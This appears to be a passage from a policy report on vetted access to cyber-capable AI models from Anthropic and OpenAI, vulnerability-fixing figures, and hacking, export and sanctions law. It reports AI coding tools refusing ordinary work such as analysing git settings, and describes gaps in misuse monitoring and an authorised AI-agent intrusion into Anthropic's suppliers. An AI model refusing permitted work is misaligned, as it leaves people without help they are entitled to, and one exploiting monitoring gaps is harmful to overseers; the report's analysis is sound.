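Every tier includes the Mythos models. Everyone is barred from some uses, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data and any request with "stated malicious intent". Anthropic (2026) wrote in a September approval email to one company that its classifiers would keep blocking ransomware development whatever the customer's status.

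For Defense, an organisation gives its legal name, address and registration number, and an individual shows a physical identity document and may have to take a live selfie. Both also describe their security work. This information establishes who they are but gives little indication of what they will do.

Red Team applicants must show that they already do offensive work. A security firm needs only one piece of evidence in its own name, such as a recent CVE credit or CREST accreditation. A smaller firm with neither can offer a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report or client reference. A company's internal red team needs proof of an established security programme, such as a paid bug bounty that has run for 12 months. Both internal and government red teams must also confirm that someone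 with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

Anthropic prefers evidence it can check in a public registry, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. This makes it harder to apply under an invented company. However, most of the evidence shows that an applicant is competent and legally exists, which Peter Williams's employer could easily have shown.

Specialized access is for teams that test systems such as power grids, aircraft software and transfers between banks. They must prove they are authorized to test those systems and list what the Red Team tier prevents them from doing. Running a power grid isn't enough to qualify. Former Glasswing members move into this tier without a new review for current models.

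The programme also checks how customers protect their accounts. Defense users need multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. From 15 December 2026, this must be a phishing-resistant form. The two higher tiers already require that, along with devices that the organisation controls, limits on outgoing network connections, and background checks on staff. The help page is inconsistent about API keys, the credentials that let software use the model. Its application instructions tell higher-tier customers to replace the keys every week, while its set-up instructions tell them to turn the keys off.

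The customer attests that these security controls are in place. It runs the background checks itself, and Anthropic doesn't say what they must cover. DigitalMint, whose negotiators worked with BlackCat, could truthfully have confirmed that it ran background checks.

Approval covers work on a customer's own code and systems, and independent bug bounty research. A penetration testing firm needs a second approval before it can use the model for clients. Its staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client never sees the raw output. These rules prevent an approved firm from reselling access to strangers.

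### Monitoring and loss of access

Anthropic requires members of the programme to let it retain data to look for misuse. For Mythos models, the retention period is 30 days by default. The programme also normally requires that people be able to review what the automated checks flag.

Some large customers are exempt from data retention because they handle sensitive data, and they can still use the programme for internal work. Anthropic is developing a system that would monitor data stored on a customer's own infrastructure. Until that system is ready, Anthropic can see less of these customers' work, and seeing customers' work is one of the main advantages an AI company has over other vetters.

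Retaining conversations also creates a risk for honest researchers. If Mara uses the model to examine an unfixed flaw, her conversation may describe a zero-day well, and Anthropic will hold a copy. An employee could abuse access to that copy, as one at HackerOne did by copying bug reports.

Anthropic may review, narrow or withdraw a customer's access "at any time in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can apply again after seven days, and approved customers can contest individual blocks using a form provided in the September email. The help page does not describe a way to appeal to anyone outside the company.

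### Military, intelligence and police customers

According to the October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, the company may turn an organisation away depending on whether its main business is protecting systems, whether Anthropic can verify it, and whether local law could force it to share access. Anthropic also said it takes "a more cautious approach" when an applicant primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, because they are more likely to pass on the capabilities or put them to another use.

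The caution applies to the next recipient, about whom little can be learned from the applicant's own record. It would probably have applied to Trenchant, which built exploits for the Five Eyes governments, even if every employee had been honest. A government red team that tests its own systems can still apply for the second tier. Anthropic seems more worried about suppliers whose customers attack other people's systems.

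A later version of the help page, which covers Mythos 5.2, leaves out this passage. Anthropic may have changed the policy or only shortened the page. The published rules never included a threshold for too much government business or guidance on how an applicant could overcome the concern.

Anthropic says it reviews every applicant for Specialized, its top tier, "in depth in collaboration with the US government", but doesn't explain what officials examine or whether they can veto an applicant. Officials may know about foreign ties or an active investigation that a company can't see. Anthropic promises applicants only an emailed decision or a request for more information, whereas a security clearance applicant can read the guidelines, get written reasons for a refusal and reply to them.

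The US government has already affected who could use these models. Earlier in 2026, export controls made Mythos 5 unavailable for a time, and Anthropic restored it for a set of American organisations after the government approved. SecurityWeek reported in August that Anthropic was expanding Mythos access alongside US government partners. A European grid operator that wants the least restricted tool for testing its own equipment therefore depends partly on US officials. Anthropic says it is working with the US government to make more organisations abroad eligible.

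### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI launched a scheme called Trusted Access for Cyber in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity online, and companies could request access for a whole team. OpenAI now calls the scheme Daybreak. In August it introduced two tiers, Blue and Red, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model*. *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model* (Moon, 2026) reports that the higher tier came with a more advanced security model.

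A still stronger model, GPT-6 Cyber, followed on 5 November. OpenAI initially limited it to a small number of approved customers because of concerns about misuse (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). According to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026), an organisation needs Daybreak Red membership and then a further approval for this model. Red members must also use single sign-on, which lets an employer control its staff's accounts from one place, and enforce multi-factor authentication. OpenAI plans to extend the model to all Red customers.

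OpenAI's tests show why it was cautious. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026), GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 Linux vulnerabilities and wrote working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for an earlier OpenAI model using the same software. OpenAI rated the new model's cyber capabilities Critical, up from High for the previous security model.

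Both companies check identity and account security, and both reserve their least restricted access for organisations. OpenAI also emphasises the model's own behaviour, and its *GPT‑6 Cyber* describes training the model to stay within the scope that researchers set. If a tester lists the hospital phones she may attack, such a model should leave the others alone, which helps prevent both mistakes and misconduct. But the model cannot independently verify that the hospital agreed. People can also lie about having a defensive purpose or obtain access nobody granted them, so neither company can rely on its approval process alone.

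### Mara applies

Mara applies to Anthropic as an individual because she works alone. She proves her identity, describes her bug hunting, confirms her account security and hopes for an answer in two days. It is unclear whether she needs a track record. Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) says researchers with a record of reported vulnerabilities can apply for Defense access. The help page doesn't list such a record as a requirement, although it tells applicants to make their bug bounty profiles public.

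If Anthropic approves the researcher, she can ask Mythos 5.2 whether the crash in her phone's video decoder is a real vulnerability. Checking a flaw is Defense work, but developing an exploit belongs to the Red Team tier, which is closed to individuals. A crash may be enough to report the flaw, but a vendor that doubts its severity may want to see an exploit, as happened with the Dolby decoder. The rules don't define where validation becomes exploit development, so in practice she will find the limit when a classifier stops her.

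Mara could form a company. If it had a recent CVE credit in its own name, it would meet one of Anthropic's criteria for a Red Team firm, even if she were its only employee. Without that or a similar credential, it would need to be a year old and have two certified testers. Either way, it would have to attest to background checks, presumably on Mara, and it might still not be approved.

Anthropic's rules cover a researcher who finds a flaw in a phone and reports it to the vendor or claims a bounty. They don't explicitly permit her to sell it to a broker. If she found the flaw with the model in January and sold it in March, the conversation might already be past the 30-day retention period, and Anthropic would have no direct view of the sale.

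At OpenAI, Mara could start by verifying her identity, as individuals have done since the scheme launched. She almost certainly can't get GPT-6 Cyber, because she would have to belong to a tier for organisations. It is less clear how much exploit development OpenAI would allow her below that tier, and this may again depend on how the model responds to each request.

### An exploit broker applies

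Larkfield, a hypothetical broker with a dozen staff in Texas, buys unfinished phone exploits from people like Mara, makes them reliable and sells them to two US agencies. It wants to use an AI model for the engineering. That work is exploit development, so Larkfield needs Anthropic's Red Team tier.

Larkfield might struggle to provide the evidence. A CVE credit normally comes from disclosing a flaw, which a broker avoids because the exploits it sells would stop working once the flaw was fixed. But if Larkfield also runs an accredited penetration testing business, it could meet this requirement with work unrelated to its exploit sales.

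The intended use is a bigger obstacle. Larkfield owns the phones in its laboratory but not the software it attacks, and it doesn't plan to report the flaws to the vendor. Selling the results to an agency looks like work for a customer. In October, Anthropic's rules limited such services to code and systems that the customer owns or operates, but an agency's targets are other people's phones. The later version describes the service as security work for a customer and doesn't repeat that condition.

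Neither version mentions exploit brokers by name. The programme's defensive purpose and the October warning about government customers suggest that Anthropic would refuse Larkfield. But the rules also permit exploit development and let security firms serve clients, so a reviewer would have to decide which description fits Larkfield. If Anthropic approved only the testing business, it would have to tell from the prompts whether a phone exploit was for a hospital's test or an agency's operation.

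OpenAI's decision is just as hard to predict. According to TrustList, OpenAI intends GPT-6 Cyber for studying a flaw, recreating it on test systems where the user has permission, and checking that a patch works. Larkfield could do the first two in its laboratory without accessing a stranger's phone. These intended uses imply a defensive customer, but Larkfield's sale would happen later, outside the work visible to the model. OpenAI must also approve each customer separately, and can refuse one whose business it distrusts.

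### How many flaws the partners found and fixed

Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Reuters. Anthropic's own scanning of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 were rated high or critical in severity. Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher, because the data comes from a survey of only some partners. That is a large extrapolation, and partners that found many vulnerabilities may have been more willing to answer.

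There is no public figure for how many of the 129,000 the partners fixed. Companies often repair their own products and services without announcing each flaw. The best outside evidence is *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026), an analysis by the research institute Epoch AI. Notable organisations disclosed about 1,300 high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities in June, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Mythos. Vendors usually publish these disclosures along with a fix, so many fixes were probably reaching users. Other AI tools may also have contributed to the increase.

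Some partners struggled to keep up with the flaws the model found. *Anthropic's New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (Dudley and Burke, 2026) reports that Mythos found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint in April alone. In a recorded meeting in May, a manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to patch them. Attackers had broken into hundreds of organisations through SharePoint the year before, so the fixes were worth a great deal of effort.

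Open-source software offers more public detail, because Anthropic reports many of those flaws itself. These were its figures on 2 November 2026, as compiled by Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 37,966 |
| Candidates reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Flaws for which maintainers had published a fix | 629 |
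| Fixes marked as such in Anthropic's public ledger | 217 |

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 candidates, a fix rate of 0.6%, and calls the result a staggering failure. But most of the candidates had not reached a maintainer, and Anthropic's public ledger omits many fixes. Comparing the 629 published fixes with the 5,087 reported flaws gives a rate of about 12%. Many of the reports were also recent, since Anthropic had added 4,613 entries to the ledger in the previous two months. VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and its argument is most useful as a warning against counting findings as repairs.

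Its criticism of report quality is stronger. Outside reviewers judged 94.2% of the flaws they checked to be valid, but Anthropic counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that maintainers decline to fix. The maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, examined 34 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six had low severity, according to Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything. The model saves its operator time, but someone still has to check its work, often a volunteer in the case of open source.

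The ledger listed two duplicates in September and about 1,650 in November. VulnCheck argues that the longer a finding waits, the more likely someone else is to find and fix it. If all the November duplicates were independent discoveries, more than a fifth of the 7,349 entries then in the ledger would be bug collisions, which would fit the expectation that AI makes rediscovery more common. But Anthropic may have reported some of the same flaws twice, so the true share could be much lower.

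VulnCheck also notes that attackers are known to have used only two of 442 catalogued flaws credited to Anthropic, and doubts that the rest are much use to them. But attacks should also be rare if the programme is working, because its purpose is to get flaws fixed before anyone exploits them. The low number could therefore reflect either harmless flaws or prevented attacks.

OpenAI's results are smaller but better matched to the capacity to fix flaws. GPT-6 Cyber produced evidence and repeatable tests for 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated high severity. Bot Mutiny reports that Mozilla began releasing fixes soon after receiving the findings. Unlike many open-source projects, Mozilla had a paid engineering team ready to act on them.

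In October, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that "we haven't yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." It said that finding vulnerabilities had become easier than ever, and launched an opt-in scanner for open-source projects. Trusted access has helped defenders find more flaws. The benefit to the public depends on how many fixes reach people's devices.

### The cost of false blocks

Restricting cyber requests by default interferes with ordinary work. In April 2026, Helton asked Anthropic's coding tool to look for patterns in the settings of git, a program that tracks changes to code. The tool refused, citing the company's usage policy (Helton, 2026, *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*). Van de Meer's blocked session in September came with a notice that the safeguards sometimes flag work unrelated to security.

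Approval reduces these interruptions but does not end them. Anthropic warns customers in every tier to expect some blocks on permitted work. Even a short delay can matter during an attack. A hospital's security team that has never applied for approval may discover the restriction only when it needs help analysing malware, and could then face a two-day wait.

Complaints from a few bloggers can't show how common false blocks are. Anthropic could settle much of the argument by publishing how often its classifiers block legitimate work in each tier and how many customers successfully contest a block. Those figures would also help security teams decide whether they can rely on the model in an emergency.

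### Whether private companies should decide

The case for letting AI companies decide is mainly practical. They know what their models can do, can change safeguards quickly and can cut off a customer while an attack is under way. A government licence would probably take longer, and would not let officials see in real time how someone uses the model.

Decisions about who may use these models increasingly affect who can compete in security. Anthropic sells its own code-scanning service, Claude Security, which runs on Mythos 5.2. The company accepts applications from firms whose staff use the model for clients, and for some defensive products that don't give customers direct access to the model. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. That limit makes sense for security, because an approved firm might otherwise sell access to unapproved people,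 but it also means Anthropic is setting the terms for potential competitors.

Anthropic admits companies that specialise in attack tools as well as traditional defenders. Escape, whose whole platform is offensive security software, announced that it had joined the earlier version of the programme for its research. A few announced approvals aren't enough to judge whether Anthropic's decisions are consistent, because rejected firms have little reason to publicise their rejections.

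In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body bringing together companies and governments might eventually be ideal for running projects like Glasswing. Such a body could also hear appeals and check whether similar applicants get similar answers. Under the October programme, Anthropic still made the decisions, apart from the US government's role in the top tier. A modest improvement would be to give rejected applicants a reason and let someone outside the sales and safeguards teams review disputed cases.

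### Independent researchers at a disadvantage

An AI company handling many applications can reduce some of the risk with little effort by accepting them only from organisations. Organisations have registered addresses, can discipline staff, may notice if someone misuses an account, and cannot disappear as easily as an individual can.

The rule is still crude, since Williams and the BlackCat responders all worked for respectable organisations. If Mara has a long disclosure record, it is better evidence of her conduct than a business registration. She also has no security department to set up network controls and complete the attestations.

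A third option would be to let individuals with long disclosure records develop exploits in a closed environment run by the AI company or a bug bounty platform. Mara could build the full attack against a test phone and send the result directly to the vendor, and the company could more easily see what happened to the exploit. This would cost more to run than an identity check, and newcomers would still need a way to earn their first credits.

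### Models that need no approval

An *open-weight model* is one whose developer publishes the model's files, so anyone with suitable computers can run it. No company can check each user, read the conversations or withdraw access. The strongest open-weight models are some months behind the best restricted ones, so critics argue that approval programmes inconvenience honest researchers but barely delay attackers.

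A delay of months can still matter when models are improving this fast. OpenAI's new model exploited more than five times as many Linux flaws as the earlier one under the same conditions. If attackers have to use something closer to the older model, defenders have a real advantage for a while. They lose much of it if the vulnerabilities the better model finds are still unfixed when an equally capable open model appears. Anthropic predicted in April that it would "not be long" before such capabilities spread.

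Restrictions also influence which model honest researchers choose. If Mara keeps getting blocked, she can move her work to an open model on her own computer, where the unfixed flaw she is studying stays private. The AI companies then lose her as a customer, along with the chance to notice if she starts attacking people.

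## Where the law separates research, trade and crime

Hacking laws, export controls and sanctions apply to Mara whichever AI model or other tool she uses. Hacking laws depend on whether a computer's owner agreed to the access, export controls depend mainly on which country receives the code, and sanctions depend on who the buyer is, so Mara can comply with one and break another with the same file.

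### Permission in American law

The main US hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986, makes it a crime, among other things, to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation or by going beyond the access one has. Suppose Mara is an American living in the United States. She can attack her own phone, but if she sends the same video to a stranger's phone and reads the messages on it, she commits an offence, even if she only wanted to see whether the exploit worked.

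For years it was unclear what counted as exceeding one's authorized access under the CFAA. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money, which police rules forbade. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the CFAA, because he was entitled to use the database and his reason for using it was irrelevant. According to *DOJ's Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, the Court found that breaking a company's written computer-use policy is not in itself a crime.

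In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors, for the first time, not to charge good-faith security research. The policy, set out in the department's *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, takes its definition of such research from a recommendation on copyright law. The researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw in good faith, and in a way designed to avoid harm. The findings must be used primarily to make that class of device or service, or its users, safer.

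The definition therefore covers both the access and what the researcher does with the finding. If Mara entered a stranger's server to confirm a flaw, changed nothing and told the owner that day, she would probably qualify. If she took the details to a broker, she would struggle to show that she had used them mainly to protect anyone. If she had looked for the flaw to extort the owner, she would match the department's own example of bad faith. Claiming to do research is "not a free pass", according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*.

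The law firm Crowell & Moring discusses a harder case, that of people who demonstrate a flaw in cryptocurrency software by transferring other people's money to themselves, then demand a bounty before returning it. They may have kept the money from a thief who would have found the same flaw, but holding it until the owner pays looks a lot like extortion. The firm could not say in 2022 how prosecutors would treat it.

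Under the policy, the department also won't charge someone merely for breaking a public website's terms of service, and it doesn't accept that such a breach automatically cancels a user's permission. The owner can still withdraw permission expressly, for example in a clear cease-and-desist letter that the researcher receives and understands. A company that dislikes Mara's questions can therefore put her in a much weaker position by sending such a letter.

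The policy protects researchers less than a law would, because a defendant can't enforce it in court and the department can change it without Congress. It does make an unusual prosecution less likely, since prosecutors must consult the department's computer crime section before they bring charges. Crowell & Moring notes that the policy doesn't affect civil lawsuits under the CFAA. States also have their own hacking laws, so Mara could meet every part of the definition and still face a lawsuit or a state charge.

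Permission is also a poor predictor of what a researcher will do later. The U.S. Department of Justice requires prosecutors to prove that the defendant knowingly accessed a computer, or an area of one, that was off limits to her. Later misuse of information she was entitled to obtain is not enough. If Mara finds a flaw on her own phone and sells it, she has not committed an access offence by finding it, even though the owners of all the other phones with the same flaw had no say.

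### The dispute between Anthropic and Cathedral

Companies often give researchers permission in advance by publishing the rules of a bug bounty or disclosure programme. Cathedral, a security startup founded by four former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, used AI agents to look for a way into Anthropic's systems. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that the test took place under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme. By Cathedral's account, the agents got in within 12 hours through third-party software that Anthropic used for sales, personnel and IT. They reached salary details, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about advanced models.

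Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited set of business systems, but said it had not reached customers' conversations, source code or model weights. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Cathedral had also spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the other products. Cathedral's claim of hours is compatible with this if it counted only the route that worked. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day.

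The companies also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic said Cathedral had not fully followed the bounty rules or truthfully disclosed everything it did inside the systems, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026). Cathedral replied that it had accessed as little data as possible, in line with good research practice. Alex Stamos, security chief at the AI company Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's draft report for the Washington Post and said the researchers had found a significant problem. He thought Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. His view supports the finding's value but doesn't settle whether Cathedral stayed within the rules.

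The legal position depends on which rule Anthropic thinks Cathedral broke, and that isn't clear. Under the Justice Department's policy, an incomplete report would not by itself turn permitted access into a crime. But if the rules put suppliers' software entirely off limits, Cathedral may never have had permission to attack it. Anthropic could also hardly authorise an attack on a supplier's servers.

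The good-faith definition might not settle the matter either, because Cathedral sells security tools and a successful attack on a famous AI company is excellent publicity. But almost every professional researcher gains some reputation or income from a finding, so a prosecutor who read "solely" strictly would exclude most of them. Logs showing which files the agents opened, and whether they stopped after proving the flaw, would be better evidence than either company's description of its motives.

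### Research defences in Britain and Portugal

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to access a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised, and it has no defence for a researcher with good intentions. In a November 2020 survey by CyberUp, a group campaigning to reform the Act, 80% of the security professionals surveyed feared prosecution for doing their jobs. The survey didn't count actual prosecutions, but the fear of one can be enough to stop someone from testing.

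The security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised a statutory defence in December 2025, and in May 2026 the government announced plans to amend the Act. People briefed on the plans told reporters that the defence would cover only scanning of internet-facing systems, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*. Researchers would have to be British nationals with an accreditation that about 300 people hold, some 0.4% of the skilled workforce. They would also have to do the tests themselves and stop as soon as they found a flaw.

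If Mara qualified, she could find that a server might be vulnerable but could not confirm it. Owners often want proof before they act, so her report would be easy to ignore. The plans also left open whether the defence would cover tests by an AI agent. Jen Ellis, a policy consultant who advises the government, said that requirements based on jobs or certificates would "criminalise the individual, not the act."

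The government worries that a broad defence would give criminals legal cover. But The Record says Germany, France, the Netherlands, Belgium and the United States have less restrictive rules, and none has reported trouble prosecuting cybercriminals as a result. This is reasonable evidence against the worst fears, though a country might not notice or publicise cases its prosecutors dropped. The Home Office said in May that it was still refining the proposal.

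Portugal adopted a broader exemption when it amended its cybercrime law in December 2025. The exemption protects people whose only aim is to find vulnerabilities and improve security by disclosing them. They must do no more than is necessary, avoid disrupting services or altering data, and promptly tell the system's owner and the national cybersecurity authority. They may not use phishing, malware or denial-of-service attacks, or seek payment beyond their normal professional earnings. They have ten days after the fix to delete any data they obtained.

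These conditions mostly concern what the researcher does, so an unknown student can qualify, while a certified expert can be excluded for copying too much data. Some conditions still need interpretation, and a court might have to decide whether a large bug bounty counts as normal earnings for someone who lives on bounties. The exemption also applies only under Portuguese law. If Mara moved to Lisbon and tested a server in London without permission, she could satisfy Portuguese law and still break British law.

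### State AI bills and authorised testing

American states have started to regulate the AI models that security researchers use. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examines ten measures in seven states, four of which are already law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. Disclose.io, which campaigns for legal protection for researchers, found that none of the measures creates an offence or liability for researchers. They require large AI developers to do things like publish safety frameworks and report incidents. But none contains a *safe harbour*, a rule that expressly protects good-faith, authorised research with an AI model.

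Two of the bills, in Michigan and Illinois, include any cyberattack "conducted by or assisted by" a model among the risks that developers must plan for, and they do not distinguish a criminal from a penetration tester with a signed contract. California and several other states use a narrower description, covering only attacks in which the model acts with no meaningful human oversight. That excludes attacks that a person directs step by step, but it could include an automated scan of a hospital's network that the hospital has agreed to.

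Connecticut defines a cyberattack as access without authorisation, or beyond what was authorised, that impairs data or a system. A test the hospital agreed to is therefore not a cyberattack, and the developer doesn't have to plan for it as a risk. But the developer can still block Mara's request. A safe harbour would prevent it from treating authorised testing as misuse.

Most of the bills set the threshold at more than 50 or 100 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than an ordinary security test causes. Disclose.io expects an indirect effect, because a developer with a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks has another reason to refuse an ambiguous request. It labels this as an inference. AI companies already blocked such requests before legislators drafted the bills, so it would be hard to attribute a particular refusal to a state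 law.

### Export controls on intrusion software

Even when everyone involved has given permission, Mara may need a licence to send her work abroad. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement under which 42 countries, including the United States and Russia but not China, control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. In December 2013 its members added items related to *intrusion software*, which they define as software that is designed to evade monitoring tools or defeat protective measures, and that either extracts or changes data or makes a program run instructions from outside.

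The controls apply more to the systems and technology around intrusion software than to the software itself. They cover systems for generating, operating, delivering or communicating with it, such as the control panel that a surveillance company sells to a police force. They also cover the technology for developing it. These controls might therefore cover Mara's notes on how to build her exploit but not the finished exploit.

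Members have to put the controls into their own laws, and the US Commerce Department proposed a very broad version in May 2015. It planned to refuse licences by default for items with zero-day capabilities. Google warned that it might need tens of thousands of licences. Vulnerability researchers constantly exchange technical details across borders, often within hours of a discovery, and even explaining them to a foreign colleague in the same American office can count as an export. Happe and colleagues list cross-border sharing and international bug bounties among the activities such rules hinder.

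In 2015 HP withdrew from a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because of uncertainty over the controls, even though the contest was meant to get flaws reported to vendors. The United States declined to adopt the text as written and went back to the other members to renegotiate it.

In December 2017 the members agreed on narrower wording. They exempted technology exchanged for vulnerability disclosure or cyber incident response. They also excluded ordinary software updates and replaced the broad word "operation" with "command and control", which is closer to what an attacker does with a hacked device. Under this version, Mara can send a flaw and its exploit to a South Korean phone maker to get the flaw fixed, but the disclosure exemption doesn't cover sending the same notes to a South Korean spy agency that wants to keep the phone vulnerable.

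The US rule took effect in March 2022. It requires licences for the listed items, but an exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports covers most countries. The exception does not cover embargoed countries, or most government customers in a longer list of countries that includes China, Russia and the United Arab Emirates. In some of those countries it also excludes many private customers, with allowances for vulnerability disclosure and incident response.

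Exporters also lose the exception if they know, or have reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer without its owner's authorisation. So an American broker would probably need a licence to export a listed item to a police force for hacking suspects' phones, even in an allied country. The US government can then consider the customer and decide whether to allow the sale.

EU Regulation 2021/821 requires exporters to get authorisation before sending listed intrusion items outside the EU, though they can usually send them between member states without it. The regulation also covers unlisted tools for covert surveillance if a national authority warns the exporter that the customer may use them for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that learns of such a use through its own checks must tell the authority. This is a sensible way to cover products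 that nobody thought to list, but it works best when exporters check carefully and report what they find.

Export controls generally exempt information that is available to the public. A researcher may need a licence to send exploit notes to one customer in Abu Dhabi, but can publish the same notes on a website that anyone there can read. The exemption protects open research, but it also means that the controls cannot keep published techniques from any country. The controls are also hard to enforce against someone who secretly sends an encrypted file.

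### Former US intelligence staff in the United Arab Emirates

The best-known American prosecution in this area involved hacking services rather than the sale of an exploit. In September 2021 the Justice Department announced an agreement with Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, who had worked for US intelligence agencies or the military. They had been senior managers at a company in the United Arab Emirates that hacked phones and computers for the Emirati government.

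Before that, the three men had worked for an American company that also served the Emirates but had US government approval, on conditions that included a ban on targeting Americans. At the start of 2016 they moved to the Emirati company. Their former employer had warned staff that such work was a "defence service" under arms export rules, and that Americans could not provide it to the new company without separate approval, which the three men never obtained.

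At the Emirati company, they and their colleagues built two systems, Karma and Karma 2, which could break into iPhones without any action by the owner. Apple's updates weakened the first system in September 2016, so the team built the second around a different exploit. The FBI told Apple about that flaw in the summer of 2017, and an update in August limited it. Reuters reported in 2019 that the wider Emirati operation had targeted activists and journalists.

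Prosecutors charged the three men with conspiring to break the arms export rules and conspiring to commit hacking and fraud. The export charge concerned whom they had helped without a licence, and the hacking and fraud charge concerned the victims, who had not consented. A foreign government's approval was therefore no defence under either US law.

Under the agreement, the men admitted the facts, paid a total of $1,685,000 and were barred for life from holding a US security clearance. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if the men complied. The penalties were light compared with a prison sentence for hacking. Because there was no trial, no judge had to decide where lawful advice to a foreign agency ends.

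The case is a clear warning to Americans who move abroad with their skills, but it also shows that licensing offers limited protection to potential targets. With a licence, much of the same expertise could have gone to the same government. Conditions such as the ban on targeting Americans would have protected some people, but an Emirati activist's protection would have depended on what US officials allowed and whether anyone checked compliance.

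### Sanctions on a particular buyer

Sanctions can forbid a sale because of who the buyer is. On 24 February 2026 the United States sanctioned the Russian exploit broker Operation Zero and its owner, Sergey Zelenyuk. According to a summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie, *US Sanctions Russian Zero-Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets*, the State Department's action was the first under a US law on the theft of intellectual property. The Treasury also used its separate powers against malicious cyber activity.

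The sanctions freeze any property under US jurisdiction that belongs to the listed people and companies, and generally bar Americans from transactions with them. Without a licence from the Treasury, Mara can't sell Operation Zero an exploit, buy one from it, or sell it support for an exploit it already has. The ban applies to her even if she lives abroad, and covers harmless products as well as attacks. The Treasury can impose civil penalties on someone who didn't know the buyer was on the list, so she has good reason to check a buyer's real identity before accepting payment.

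The ban also covers any company in which sanctioned people or companies own a combined share of at least 50%, directly or indirectly. If Zelenyuk owned 30% of a new broker and Operation Zero owned 20%, Mara could not deal with that broker, even if it wasn't on any sanctions list itself.

According to The Hacker News, the others sanctioned include a company in the Emirates that Zelenyuk set up, probably in part to get around sanctions on Russian bank accounts, and Advance Security Solutions, another exploit broker. The Treasury also sanctioned two men for working with Operation Zero. A foreign researcher who sells to Operation Zero is not automatically under the same ban as an American, but she could break US law by routing the payment through an American bank, and she could be sanctioned herself.

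Searching a sanctions list for a buyer's name is easier for Mara than judging the buyer's intentions, but the list includes only buyers the US government has already identified. Operation Zero had been active since at least 2021, and Peter Williams made all his sales to it before the sanctions, so prosecutors relied on trade secret law instead. A new broker with the same customers and different owners could operate for years before being added to the list.

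### One exploit under three laws

Mara writes her exploit at home in the United States and runs it on her own phone. She has permission, nothing leaves the country, and there is no buyer, so writing it is generally lawful. Her intent could matter elsewhere. In Britain, for example, it is an offence to make such a tool intending it to be used in a computer crime.

| What Mara does next | Permission | Export controls | Sanctions |
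|---|---|---|---|
| Tests it on the hospital's phones under contract | The hospital has agreed | Nothing goes abroad | No listed party |
| Tests it on a stranger's phone | Nobody has agreed, so this is an offence | Nothing goes abroad | No listed party |
| Reports it to a phone maker in South Korea | She used only her own phone | Disclosure exemption applies | No listed party |
| Sells it with her notes to an Emirati agency | She used only her own phone | She needs a licence | No listed party |
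| Sells it with her notes to Operation Zero | She used only her own phone | She needs a licence | The sale is forbidden |

The laws can overlap. If Mara knows that a buyer plans to break into particular phones illegally, prosecutors might charge her with helping with the hacking or conspiring in it, even if she never touches the phones. If she had stolen the exploit from an employer, selling it would be a crime no matter who bought it.

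Suppose instead that she sells it to Larkfield, the hypothetical broker in Texas. She has attacked only her own phone, the code has stayed in the United States, and Larkfield is not under sanctions. She has probably broken none of these laws, as long as she has no reason to know of an unlawful use or export. If Larkfield later sells the exploit abroad, Larkfield is responsible for getting a licence, and nobody has to tell her where the exploit went.

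## Rules of conduct proposed to separate defensive from offensive work

A researcher can obey every applicable law and still sell an exploit that ends up on a dissident's phone. Researchers, governments and vendors have proposed rules of conduct for cases the law leaves open. How much a rule helps depends on what outsiders can observe, who checks compliance, what happens to violators, and whether it applies to the people most likely to cause harm.

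### Ethics rules for researchers

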